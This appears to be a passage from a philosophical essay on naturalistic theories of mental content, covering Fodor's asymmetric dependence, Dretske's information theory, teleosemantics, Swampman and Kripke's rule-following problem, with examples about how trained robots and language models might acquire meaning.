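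Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would let H mean "horse" in this case, but not for a farmer who works at night and gets half of his H states from cows. Another proposal is to count only what triggers H under normal conditions, such as daylight. Fodor objected that even if H means "horse" in daylight, something has to explain why it still means "horse" at night, rather than "horse or cow". A naturalised theory has to explain this without relying on what we already know H means.

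In 1999, Robert Rupert proposed that a mental symbol for a natural kind, such as a species or a chemical, refers to the kind that is most *efficient* at triggering it, meaning the kind that triggers it in the largest share of encounters. Suppose a farmer with a mental symbol H has met 100 horses and 1,000 cows. Horses triggered H in 90% of encounters and cows in 1%, so H refers to horses. It would still refer to horses if he met 20,000 cows and they triggered H 200 times, even though cows would then have triggered it more often in total. Cows on dark nights might trigger H at a much higher rate than 1%, but the theory excludes them because they are not a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises the case of a child who has heard "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" far more often than she has seen a pig. The question may trigger her symbol for pigs more efficiently than pigs do, in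 which case the theory implies that the symbol refers to the question.

### Fixing content during a learning period

Dretske's own solution separates the information a state carries on a given occasion from the information it developed to carry. He compares a brain state to a patch of blue ink on a map. The function of blue ink on maps is to carry information about water, so the patch means that there is water at a certain place even if the map-maker was careless and there is none. Dretske thinks brain states acquire their functions through learning, without anyone assigning them. A child sees birds and other things, gets feedback on what she calls them, and develops a state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state still means "bird", so she is wrong.

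On this proposal, the farmer learned about horses as a boy, in daylight, from horses alone. That period fixed the content of H as "horse", so applying H to the 10 cows was a mistake.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for years, and people refine their concepts throughout their lives. In *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Cummins (1989) also objects that the proposal covers only learned representations, although some may be innate, and that it requires perfect performance during learning, which few learners ever achieve.

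A more damaging objection is that the boy's lessons fit "horse or cow on a dark night" just as well as "horse". If he had seen a cow on a dark night during his training, it would presumably have triggered H, since nothing in the training had taught him to tell such a cow from a horse. A naturalised theory can't settle the matter by appealing to his father's intention to teach him about horses.

Dretske does answer a related problem. A child who learns to recognise water has also responded only to things that contain oxygen atoms, so one might ask why her concept isn't "contains oxygen". Dretske says we can test her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but which she won't call water. The same test works against him in the farmer's case. If H occurs when we show the boy a cow at night, his training made him sensitive to something that horses and dimly lit cows share. If H doesn't occur, the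 later mistakes need some other explanation, such as a change in his eyesight or in H itself.

Artiga (2012) discusses a later theory by Jesse Prinz that gives the origin of a concept a smaller role. For H to mean "horse", Prinz requires that horses would cause H in nearby possible situations and that a horse caused the farmer to acquire H. This excludes cows if he acquired H from a horse. But that horse was also a horse-shaped thing, and horse-shaped things would also cause H in nearby situations, so both conditions also allow H to mean "horse-shaped thing", which includes the cow.

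### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor offered a solution that does not rely on a learning period in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). He thought that the mind uses symbols in an inner language, and wanted to know what gives the simplest ones their content. He suggested that mistaken uses of a symbol depend on correct uses, but not the reverse.

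The details vary between his versions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia entry states the core of the theory as follows. In this statement, "X" in quotation marks is a mental symbol and X without them is a kind of thing. "X" means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. For anything Y that is not X, if Ys as such actually cause "X"s, their doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs causing "X"s.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It is not a matter of which connection came first.

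One connection depends asymmetrically on another if breaking the second would break the first, but not the other way round. Cows on dark nights trigger H because they look like horses. If horses stopped triggering H, cows would stop too. But if the farmer bought a torch and learned to tell them apart, cows would no longer trigger H and horses still would. The cow connection therefore depends asymmetrically on the horse connection, so H means "horse" and the farmer made 10 mistakes. H would still mean "horse" if cows had triggered it 90 times and horses 10 times, because on this theory meaning does not depend on frequency. This is an advantage because a nervous guard may raise many false alarms for each real intruder and still mean "intruder" every time.

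The third condition blocks some counterexamples, such as Pavlov's dog. After training, a bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Cummins imagines a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are rare, so she practises catching shrews. She practises only because the tribe needs mice, but a mouse would trigger her symbol only because she practised on shrews. The symbol's connections to mice and to shrews therefore depend on each other, even though it means "mouse". Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins finds this reply ad hoc.

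### Whether the dependence is real

Cummins also has an objection that doesn't rely on history. His example uses mice and shrews, but it works equally well for the farmer. A horse first presents a horsey look, and that look then triggers H. A cow on a dark night triggers H through the same look, so the result of breaking a connection depends on which step we break.

| Step that fails | If horses don't trigger H, do cows? | If cows don't trigger H, do horses? |
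|---|---|---|
| Horsey looks trigger H | No | No |
| The animal presents a horsey look | Yes | Yes |

Fodor needs the answers to be "no" and "yes", but neither row gives that pair. He can get it by using the first row for horses and the second for cows. Cummins admits he can't refute this move, but doubts that such a carefully arranged pair of conditionals could explain why H means "horse".

Putnam (1992), in *A Theory of Reference*, makes a similar point about the word "soldier". Soldiers cause people to use the word, and so do people pretending to be soldiers. Fodor has to deny that if pretenders did not cause uses of the word, soldiers wouldn't either. Putnam thinks that if pretenders did not cause them, the most likely reason would be that the word meant something else, and then soldiers would not cause them either. Fodor could ask us to imagine people who can always spot a pretender,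 but Putnam says that such people are very unlike us, and that describing what they know already assumes that they can refer to things.

Some causes of H may not depend on horses. In a 1994 paper, Adams and Aizawa pointed out that an electrode could trigger the relevant neurons whether or not horses did. If electrodes can trigger nearly every brain state this way, hardly any will meet the second condition.

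Fodor could answer that he offers only sufficient conditions. Boghossian describes Fodor's goal as stating, in non-semantic and non-intentional terms, what is enough for one thing to be about another. A state that fails the conditions could still have content for some other reason. But *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor can't limit the discussion to hypothetical cases in which his conditions hold. Someone has to check whether the laws governing real thinkers have the structure he describes. That seems right if the theory is supposed to explain what actual people think.

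### Whether the theory smuggles meaning in

Even if cows trigger H only because horses do, something should explain why. The obvious explanation, that H means "horse" and the farmer mistakes cows for horses, is circular if the dependence is supposed to give H its meaning.

Fodor addressed this sort of circularity with the example of protons. People can't see protons, so protons affect our thoughts only through instruments, theories and inferences, all of which involve meaning. Fodor argued that a theory of content needs only the fact that protons reliably cause the symbol for protons by some route. We can state that fact without describing the route or using the word "meaning".

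Cummins thinks this identifies content without explaining it. He compares it to defining caloric, the fluid that people once thought made things hot, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. The definition avoids circular language, but it doesn't explain what caloric is.

How much this matters depends on the theory's purpose. Fodor wanted to show that meaning fits into a physical world, and for that it may be enough to state a physical condition that guarantees content. An engineer could use the condition to test a finished robot, by changing what the robot responds to and watching which responses disappear, but she still wouldn't know what mechanism to build.

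### The horse and the light from the horse

When the farmer sees a horse, light from it enters his eyes and stimulates his retinas. H could therefore be about the pattern on his retinas instead of the horse, which is the problem of near and distant causes. If a theory picks the pattern, then the farmer's thoughts are about his own eyes. He also made no mistakes on the 10 dark nights, because the horsey pattern really was there each time.

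Asymmetric dependence seems to imply that H means the retinal pattern horses produce, rather than horses. Suppose for simplicity that horses produce only one such pattern. If that pattern stopped triggering H, horses would stop triggering it too. But if horses changed colour and shape, they would stop triggering H, while the old pattern would still trigger it. So the link between horses and H depends on the link between the pattern and H, but not the reverse.

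In reality, horses produce many patterns, as well as sounds and smells. A defender can say that no single pattern is the basic cause, because horses would still trigger H if any one pattern stopped triggering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry replies that this replaces the problem with another that is no smaller. Horses could stop triggering H while each pattern still did, so the horse connection isn't basic either, and H may have no content at all. Fodor denied that his theory leads to contents about sensory stimulation, but *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) challenges his reasons.

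Dretske worked on the same problem in a 1986 paper on misrepresentation, which Cummins examines. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this makes them swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. The magnets might represent oxygen-free water or only the direction of the field. A southern bacterium moved north swims up and dies. If its magnets represent only the direction of the field, they have not misrepresented anything.

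Dretske imagined a more complex organism that also has a temperature sensor, with both detectors controlling one inner state. That state matches the direction of oxygen-free water, but not the magnetic field or the temperature alone, because either detector can trigger it. One could still say that it represents "a change in the field or the temperature", unless the organism can learn to use new cues, in which case there is no fixed list of near causes for it to represent. Dretske expressed this in terms of the state's function, but Cummins points out that the explanation depends only on the state's match with distant conditions. He accepts that this helps to distinguish near from distant causes, but not that it helps with the disjunction problem, since mice and shrews are both distant causes.

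An engineer can apply the proposal. If the rescue robot's alarm responds to only one pattern of pixels, there is little reason to say that the alarm is about children. There is more reason to say so if the robot combines a camera, a heat sensor and a microphone, and can learn new signs that a child is in the water.

### What the theories imply for machines

These conditions concern probabilities, laws and what would happen if a connection broke, not cells, evolution or consciousness, so a silicon chip can satisfy them as well as a brain can. Dennett and Haugeland's drinks dispenser was wrong about coins only relative to somebody's purposes, but a state that meets Fodor's conditions means what it does whoever owns or uses the machine. If such a theory is correct, engineers could build a machine with original intentionality, and premise 4 of the blocking argument is false.

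If carrying information were enough for having thoughts, nearly everything would have them. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room cools, so its position carries information about the temperature. The thermostat would then have thoughts about the room, and sunburn would be a thought about ultraviolet light. Dretske accepts part of this, saying that voltmeters, thermometers and radios have "traces of mentality" and that we differ from them in how we process and use information.

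He adds that a thinker must be able to pick out one piece of information from a signal that carries many. To recognise an apple in a photograph, for example, a system has to extract the information that it is an apple and discard its colour, its size and the bowl it is in. A computer that only passed on what it received would recognise nothing, but one that responded in the same way to a letter A of any size, colour or orientation would have begun to classify. The system must also have learned this response, unless the response is innate. A thermostat neither picks out a feature from a richer signal nor learns.

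Fodor's theory credits thermostats with less meaning than a simple correlation theory does. If someone holds a match under a thermostat, its metal strip bends as if the room were warm. The match and the room both act by heating the strip, so the basic cause of the bending is the strip's own temperature. The bending always matches that temperature, so at best it has a content that it cannot misrepresent.

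The rescue robot does better than the thermostat on Dretske's account. Suppose its software learned from thousands of labelled images to give one response to children in water, whatever their clothes or position. This is close to how Dretske's child learns about birds. The fact that people chose the labels doesn't show that the alarm's meaning is borrowed, because parents choose which things to call birds and we don't conclude that their children's concepts are borrowed. A better objection is that we need a reason, without appealing to the teacher's intentions, to say that the alarm means "child" and not "child or child-sized dummy". The same objection applies to the child's concept of a bird.

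The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that no proposal for picking out the right causes without assuming meaning is generally accepted. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University who regarded the whole programme as a failure. The writer thought the programme had made important progress.

Causal theories also have difficulty with thoughts about things that have no effects, and obligation may be one of these things. No unicorn has ever caused a thought about unicorns. One reply is that such a thought combines simpler parts that do have causes, such as "horse" and "horn", as in Harnad's zebra example. A robot might likewise represent a rescue that never happens by combining "child", "lift" and "shore". But "ought" is as hard to build from parts here as it was for Harnad, and it isn't clear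 that the wrongness of leaving a child in the water causes anything beyond what the water and the child cause. If being obligatory is a natural property with effects of its own, a causal theory might cover it. If not, "ought" is more like "not" or "plus", whose objects have no causal powers. Defenders of causal theories usually allow a different explanation for such symbols, such as the role they play in reasoning.

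## Meaning explained by biological function and learning

Causal theories have trouble separating the causes that give a state its meaning from the causes that trigger it by mistake. Biologists already make a similar distinction among effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Teleosemantic theories explain content by functions of this sort, which come from natural selection, learning or some similar process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), these theories all derive the standards for correct and incorrect thoughts from the standards by which parts of an organism work properly or fail.

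### Functions and failure

Larry Wright gave the first detailed philosophical defence of a historical account of functions in the 1970s. On his 1976 definition, the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises two problems for this definition. A damaged heart that can't pump fails the first condition, so it seems to have no function and can't count as malfunctioning. The second condition admits effects that aren't functions. If a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip lets the current flow, and the grip continues because the current flows, but letting current flow isn't the grip's function.

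Karen Neander's 1991 definition avoids both problems because it refers only to predecessors and only to natural selection. A part's function is whatever parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for such parts. Joe's pineal gland has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin, even if damage has stopped it from doing so, because such glands secreted melatonin for his ancestors. Some philosophers count only recent selection, since a penguin's flippers evolved from wings but no longer have the function of flight.

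People say that a pineal gland "ought" to secrete melatonin. Defenders of teleosemantics take this as a description of what such glands are for, which doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do. A function might therefore help to explain what a robot's thoughts are about, but having a function wouldn't put the robot under a moral obligation.

The standard example in this debate is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. The theory makes room for error in five steps:

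1. In the frog's ancestors, a certain brain state often occurred when prey was nearby.
2. The state made them flick out their tongues, and this fed them when prey was there.
3. Well-fed frogs left more descendants, which inherited the mechanism.
4. The state therefore has the function of guiding the tongue to prey.
5. When a speck of ash triggers the state today, the tongue closes on ash. The state has misrepresented the ash as prey.

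Earlier frogs also snapped at ash, but those snaps did not feed them and so do not help explain why the mechanism exists. The theory answers the disjunction problem in this way, since only causes that benefited the frogs count towards the state's content.

### What the frog's state means

The word "prey" in these steps is ambiguous. The things that fed the frog's ancestors were small, dark and moving, they were mostly flies, and they were nutritious. Teleosemantic theories disagree about which of these properties the state represents.

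Ruth Millikan's theory, first set out in 1984, explains a signal's meaning by what its users need. In her account, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has fitted the two to work together. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, works through her honeybee example. A bee that has found nectar returns and dances, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that match the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. In the past, flights prompted by that dance fed the hive when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means that there is nectar there. Because a general rule links dances to places, a dance that no bee has performed before can also have a meaning.

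In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer. The consumer's job is to feed the frog, and it needed food to do this. Millikan therefore holds that the state the visual system produces means that there is frog food at a certain place and time, not that there is a pattern of light on the retina, since light doesn't feed frogs. On her account, food only had to be there often enough for the mechanism to persist, whereas Dretske's definition of information would require the state to be reliable.

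Neander's answer depends on what the system producing the state can respond to. Selection can favour a frog's visual system for responding to something only if earlier systems did respond to it, and no frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value as such. On her theory, the state means that something small, dark and moving is there. The state represents this object rather than the light it reflects, because selection favoured responding to the light as a way of responding to the object, and not the reverse. This resembles Fodor's asymmetry, but it depends on what happened in the past rather than on what would happen if a connection broke.

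David Papineau starts from desires. A desire's content is the effect it has the biological purpose of producing, and a belief's content is roughly the condition under which acting on the belief would satisfy the desire. If a man wants food and a belief sends him to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. A frog may have no beliefs or desires in this sense, and in 1998 Papineau doubted that such a simple creature's states have any definite content. In 2016 he extended the theory to simple creatures by taking a state's content to be the condition that ensures the resulting behaviour fulfils the specific function of the whole system that produces and uses the state. If that function is to get food into the frog, his answer is close to Millikan's.

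| Theory | Content of the frog's state | Is snapping at ash a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food is there | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving is there | No |
| Papineau in 1998 | Nothing definite | No definite answer |
| Papineau in 2016 | Probably that food is there | Probably |

On Neander's account, a frog can still make mistakes. Frogs with certain brain injuries try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which are not small, dark, moving things.

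Critics of Millikan say that her theory assigns contents that are too specific. An infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow standing beside it. The frog's visual state might then mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system receives no information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of producing states that match such facts. This reply is sensible, but it relies on the limits of the producer, which Neander emphasises.

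Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises another problem for Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, such as the rising sun. The climbers survive because predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the state means "no snorf here", even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it and would run to a red flag planted in a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this result. Neander's theory implies that the state means "red", which fits how the kimu would respond to the flag.

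The case favours Neander's account of what the senses represent. However, her account covers only sensory states, and we cannot perceive the future or a duty through the senses. Neander's and Millikan's approaches also differ about the rescue robot at the pond. If the robot's alarm responds to child-shaped things in the water, Neander's approach suggests that it represents a child-shaped thing, so responding to a floating doll would not be an error. On Millikan's approach, the alarm could represent a child who needs help, provided that reaching such children explains why the robot has the alarm.

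### Dretske on what learning recruits

Dretske's earlier theory fixed a state's content by the information it carried while someone was learning. In 1988 he asked why learning connects a state to a movement in the first place. Shea illustrates the account with an animal that learns to reach to the right when a light comes on:

1. The light produces a state in the animal's brain, and the light comes on when there is a peanut on the right.
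2. The animal happens to reach to the right while it is in that state, and it gets the peanut.
3. The reward strengthens the connection between the state and the movement.
4. The connection now exists because the state indicated a peanut on the right, so that is what the state means.

If the light later comes on when there is no peanut, the animal still reaches for one, and its state is false. Other things may have accompanied the light, such as a click from the apparatus, but the click didn't reward the animal. This difference gives Dretske a reason to pick the peanut, out of all the things the state indicated, as what it represents. His earlier appeal to a learning period gave him no such reason.

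The account also uses content to explain behaviour. A doorbell is ringing because someone pressed the button, but pressing the button makes it ring because of how an electrician wired it. Dretske thinks content helps explain how an animal came to be wired as it is. Electrical activity makes the animal's arm move now, but the arm is connected to that activity because of what the activity indicated in the past.

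This explanation applies only to learning from the rewards and penalties of one's own actions. It doesn't cover what an animal is born able to perceive, or what people learn by watching others.

### Shea's combination

Shea broadens the range of histories that can give a state its content, and adds a condition about present abilities. He starts with what he calls a task function, which is an outcome that meets two conditions:

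- The system produces the outcome robustly, that is, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- The outcome has a history that stabilised it. It contributed to evolutionary success, it led the system to learn to produce it, or it helped a living organism to persist. Deliberate design can take the place of such a history.

To represent something, a system must also have internal parts that stand in a useful relation to the world, such as correlation, and must use that relation to produce the outcome. Shea describes a simple device that moves along a line to a power source. A register r varies with the device's position, another register t holds a fixed value for the target, and the difference, δ = t − r, drives the wheels until it reaches zero. If the power source is at 10 metres, the device is at 4 and r is 4, then δ is 6 and the device rolls forward until it arrives.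 If a fault makes r read 2 metres too high, r misrepresents the device's position, and the device stops at 8 metres and doesn't recharge. Whether r matches the device's position explains both this failure and the device's past successes.

Shea contrasts this with the firing pin of a rifle. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the bullet. Saying that the pin represents a pull on the trigger would add nothing to a description of the mechanism. The power-seeking device reaches the same place from many starting points, and the fact that r tracks the device's position explains what those journeys have in common.

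The other relation is structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a well-known case in rats. Each of certain brain cells is most active in a particular place, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short path before the rat moves. Correspondence alone is too common to be enough for representation. The colours of someone's neurons might happen to mirror a pattern in her surroundings, but they do not represent that pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

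Shea limits his theory to states whose content does not depend on consciousness, on justifying beliefs, on giving reasons to other people or on having the structure of sentences. The theory covers perception and the control of movement, but probably not grasping an obligation, since people who think they ought to do something can usually give and weigh reasons for it. Shea's account could therefore explain how a robot represents a child's position without explaining how it represents what it ought to do.

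### Indeterminacy and Swampman

Neander used antelopes to show that a history of selection can point to several functions at once. In her example, a new form of haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let antelopes climb to higher ground, where they found richer pasture, grew healthier and had more young. Each of these effects helps explain why selection favoured the haemoglobin. The frog's state has a similar causal chain behind it, in which responding to specks led to catching flies, and catching flies led to getting food.

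Millikan and Neander each have a rule for choosing a link, so neither theory leaves the frog's state indeterminate. But they choose different links, and a critic can ask what makes either choice correct. Some philosophers accept that there is no single answer. Dennett sees no problem with this, and Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the indeterminacy in the frog is mild, like the vagueness of "tall", and need not extend to human beliefs. If he is right, the objection does little to weaken these theories as accounts of human belief. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to build a machine that has one particular thought.

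Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment raises a different difficulty. Particles come together by coincidence to form an exact physical copy of Davidson. This copy, Swampman, talks and acts as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so his parts have no functions and, on most teleosemantic theories, he has no thoughts. Many people find this hard to believe. If Swampman is conscious, it is even harder to believe, because when he sees red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content.

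Millikan and Neander reply that intuition is a poor guide to whether Swampman could think. In 1700 it would have been natural, but wrong, to think that there could be water that wasn't H₂O. Papineau says instead that teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman is no counterexample. His critics answer that if thought reduces to selection, a thinker without a history of selection isn't even possible.

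Shea's reply is more persuasive. Content explains why behaviour succeeds or fails, and when Swampman is first created, nothing yet makes one outcome of his behaviour a success and another a failure. Once he has eaten, survived and learned from feedback, some of his dispositions will exist because of their past results, and his states will start to have content. On this view he lacks thoughts only briefly, whereas on a theory that requires an evolutionary history he could live to old age without having one.

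Unlike Swampman, a robot that leaves the factory with a copy of a trained network inherits the network's history, because the copied states are there as a result of what they did in training. But an engineer who examined only the robot's present circuits could not tell it from a robot whose identical circuits arose by chance. The philosopher Rosa Cao observes that accounts based on history fit awkwardly with both intuitions about Swampman and the practice of cognitive scientists and neuroscientists.

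### Moral concepts and truth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the weightiest objection to these theories is that they have difficulty explaining sophisticated concepts. Food, mates and shelter affect survival, so selection could favour states that track them, but it is harder to see how a history of selection could give anyone the concept of a quark, democracy or virtue.

One reply is that a mechanism with a general function can give new states specific functions. An octopus's skin can form a camouflage pattern that no octopus has worn before, and that pattern still has the function of hiding the animal against its current background. Likewise, babies probably have a mechanism whose evolved function is to recognise the people around them by their faces. When a baby, Zeb, learns his father Abe's face, the new state has the function of tracking Abe, even though the mechanism evolved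 before Abe existed. Shea thinks this works only when the mechanism has a fairly specific function. General learning mechanisms merely find patterns. If one of them picks up a loon's song, the mechanism's evolved function doesn't determine whether the new state is about loons, one particular loon or the sound.

"Ought" raises a further problem. Suppose people who thought they ought to rescue one another's children did better than people who didn't, and evolution or culture preserved the thought for this reason. By Millikan's method, the thought's content is whatever explains the benefit, perhaps that rescuing children helps everyone in the long run. But a person can believe that and still wonder whether she ought to rescue a child. The theory seems to replace a moral thought with a thought about advantage, much as it replaced "red" with "no snorf here".

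A defender can reply that a thought about what one ought to do is partly like a desire. Millikan thinks some representations describe and direct at once. A beaver's tail splash, for example, plausibly both signals danger and sends other beavers diving for cover. But work on desire-like states is less developed, and discussions of belief-like ones have dominated the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. The reply also doesn't explain how thinking one ought to act differs from being moved to act. The splash makes beavers dive without making them think they ought to, and a person can feel strongly moved to do something she doesn't think she ought to do.

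Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a more basic objection in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017). They accept that selection can direct an organism at things around it, as it has directed frogs at flies, but deny that this gives the frog a state that can be true or false. To be true, a state has to present the world as being a certain way, and a history of selection shows only that certain responses to certain things helped organisms survive and reproduce. Failing to perform a biological function, as when a heart stops pumping, is different from being false. Hutto and Myin think states with truth conditions appear only with the shared practices of language users.

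On teleosemantic theories, however, error can occur without breakdown. A healthy bee might dance properly for a patch of clover that a farmer mows a minute later. No bee has malfunctioned, but the others fly to the right spot and find nothing. The dance has the condition that there is nectar at that spot, and whether this condition holds explains whether the flight succeeds. Shea justifies content in general by its role in explanations like this.

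Hutto and Myin can answer that the explanation needs only a past match between dances and nectar, and that calling the dance "true" adds nothing. The disagreement is therefore about whether truth, in such simple cases, is anything more than the condition for success. It is hard to see what more it could be in the case of bees. The objection is much stronger for a thought about what one ought to do, because it isn't clear what kind of success would show that the thought was true.

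### What philosophers agree on

Philosophers widely accept that a theory of content must allow for error, and that correlation or correspondence alone is not enough for representation. Williams finds that those who favour structural correspondence broadly agree that a system must use the correspondence in a way that explains the system's success. He assumes for the sake of argument that such accounts can work.

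Philosophers agree much less about the rest. In the abstract for a debate on the subject, Shea writes that there is not yet a strong consensus about the nature of representation. Robert Cummins and others reject the definition of function by selection history, and Shea has said that his own theory doesn't require that definition to be the right account of biological function. Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantic theories find representations in plants and bacteria, where representations explain nothing. Defenders disagree about whether to accept such representations or add requirements that exclude them. Peter Schulte revised Neander's treatment of distant causes, and PhilArchive lists a forthcoming paper by Lance Balthazar that uses cases of colour vision to challenge the revision.

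### Training as a source of functions

Engineers train a language model or a robot's control network by adjusting it until its outputs improve. In natural selection, by contrast, variants compete and some leave more copies than others. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, concluded that some learning processes fit a general account of selection but many do not.

The early training of a language model doesn't seem to involve selection, because there is one network throughout and no population of rivals. After each prediction of the next token, an algorithm changes the model's internal connections to reduce the error. Later training on feedback is somewhat closer to selection, because it strengthens the tendencies behind replies that score well. Justin Garson's looser definition, which requires only that a process keep some things and discard others, might cover more of these cases.

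The label matters little for Shea, because he counts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. This seems the better approach. In Dretske's peanut case, the animal has a disposition because of its past results, and this explains the content. A trained network can have dispositions for the same reason, whether or not its variants competed.

Training can then determine what counts as success for a machine. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, that hardly anyone hears about it, and that a language model still answers "Warsaw". If the model has learned only to predict text, its answer succeeds, because people would still write "Warsaw". If the developers also trained it on people's ratings of whether its answers were true, Williams thinks it can have acquired the task of getting the facts right, in which case its answer fails. But raters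 reward what *seems* true to them, so one could equally say that the training stabilised answers that please raters. "Warsaw" would then succeed as long as the raters hadn't heard the news. This is the antelope problem again, because an answer's truth leads to approval, and the training could have selected for either.

It is unsettled whether functions acquired in training belong to the machine or to its makers. Shea says functions from deliberate design can't be a source of underived content, because they depend on what the designers had in mind. Engineers also choose the rewards in training, so a trained robot's functions might seem to depend on its designers as much as the drinks dispenser's do.

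Shea's own example of a child learning to clap suggests otherwise. The child claps, a parent smiles, and the child claps more, so clapping now has the function of making the parent smile. The result is still the child's own when a parent teaches it deliberately, as with the names of birds. A critic may object that children have something at stake and robots don't. Shea restricts functions based on persistence to organisms, but he doesn't restrict functions based on learning this way. He also describes his power-seeking device as gaining a function because recharging keeps it going, although it isn't an organism.

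When a reward is badly chosen, what a robot is trained to do can differ from what it was designed to do. Suppose the engineers want the rescue robot to save children, but their software rewards it whenever anything child-sized reaches the bank, and much of the practice uses dummies. The designers' purpose concerns children, but the robot's trained dispositions exist because of results with children and dummies alike. The engineers' intentions led to the reward, but the reward the robot actually received shaped those dispositions.

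A change of owner affects this robot differently from the drinks dispenser. Suppose training tied the robot's alarm to children, and a training centre then buys the robot to fetch dummies. If the alarm's meaning depends on its history, it still means "child" on the day of the sale, and each dummy that sets it off causes a false alarm, even if the new owners are pleased. If the robot keeps learning and the centre rewards it for fetching dummies, the meaning may gradually change. If it has stopped learning, the new owners can use the alarm as a signal of their own, but their purposes alone can't change what it means within the robot's own control system. This doesn't settle whether a robot with such functions also has aims of its own.

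## The view that meaning already involves norms

Some philosophers think that facts about causes, selection and training could never be enough for meaning, because they are facts about what happens or has happened, while to mean something is already to be subject to an "ought". On their view, if a woman means green by "green", there are things she ought to call green and things she ought not to. A naturalistic theory of content would then have to account for norms first.

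The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls this view normativism and reports little consensus about it. The view has a modest and a bolder version, which are easily confused. The modest version holds that norms follow from meaning, so that anyone who means green by "green" ought to use the word in certain ways. The bolder version holds that norms come first and give words and thoughts their meaning. Only the bolder version would change the order of explanation in the blocking argument.

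### Plus and quus

Much of the present debate goes back to Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

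Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. If she meant quus all along, to go on as before she should now answer 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

She might say she learned a method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any further instruction she cites in the same way.

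A more promising answer appeals to her dispositions. Before anyone asked, she was disposed to say 125, and someone who meant quus would have been disposed to say 5. But her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. A function that differs from addition only for those numbers would fit her dispositions as well as addition does.

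She is also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that when she is tired she forgets to carry and answers 115. If her dispositions fix what she means, then 115 is the right answer for the odd function she means when tired, and she has made no mistake. Asking what she would say with unlimited memory and no errors doesn't help. Nobody knows what a person with such a brain would say, and an error is just an answer that departs from what she meant, so ruling out errors assumes the meaning that her dispositions were supposed to fix.

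Kripke adds that a disposition is the wrong kind of fact, because it is a fact about what she *will* say, whereas if she means plus, 125 is what she *ought* to say.

Kripke considers whether a machine could settle the matter, since a calculator seems to embody one function rather than another. But a calculator is finite, and its parts can melt or slip. If it displays 5, it may be an adding machine that broke down or a quus machine that worked perfectly. Kripke says we decide between these by looking to what its designer intended. The drinks dispenser's errors likewise depended on its owners' purposes.

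The sceptic's argument doesn't support the view that people mean things and machines cannot, because it is about people. Kripke's response is to stop looking for a fact about the individual that determines what she means. On his account, a community counts someone as meaning plus when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and the question of what she means has no answer outside such a community.

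### Whether correctness implies an ought

Paul Boghossian gave the best-known argument for the modest claim in 1989:

1. "Green" means green for a certain speaker.
2. So it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
3. So she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green.

Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept step 2 but deny that step 3 follows from it. On their view, "correct" in step 2 only sorts uses of the word into true and false ones. We can sort people into those over and under two metres tall without implying that anyone ought to be tall.

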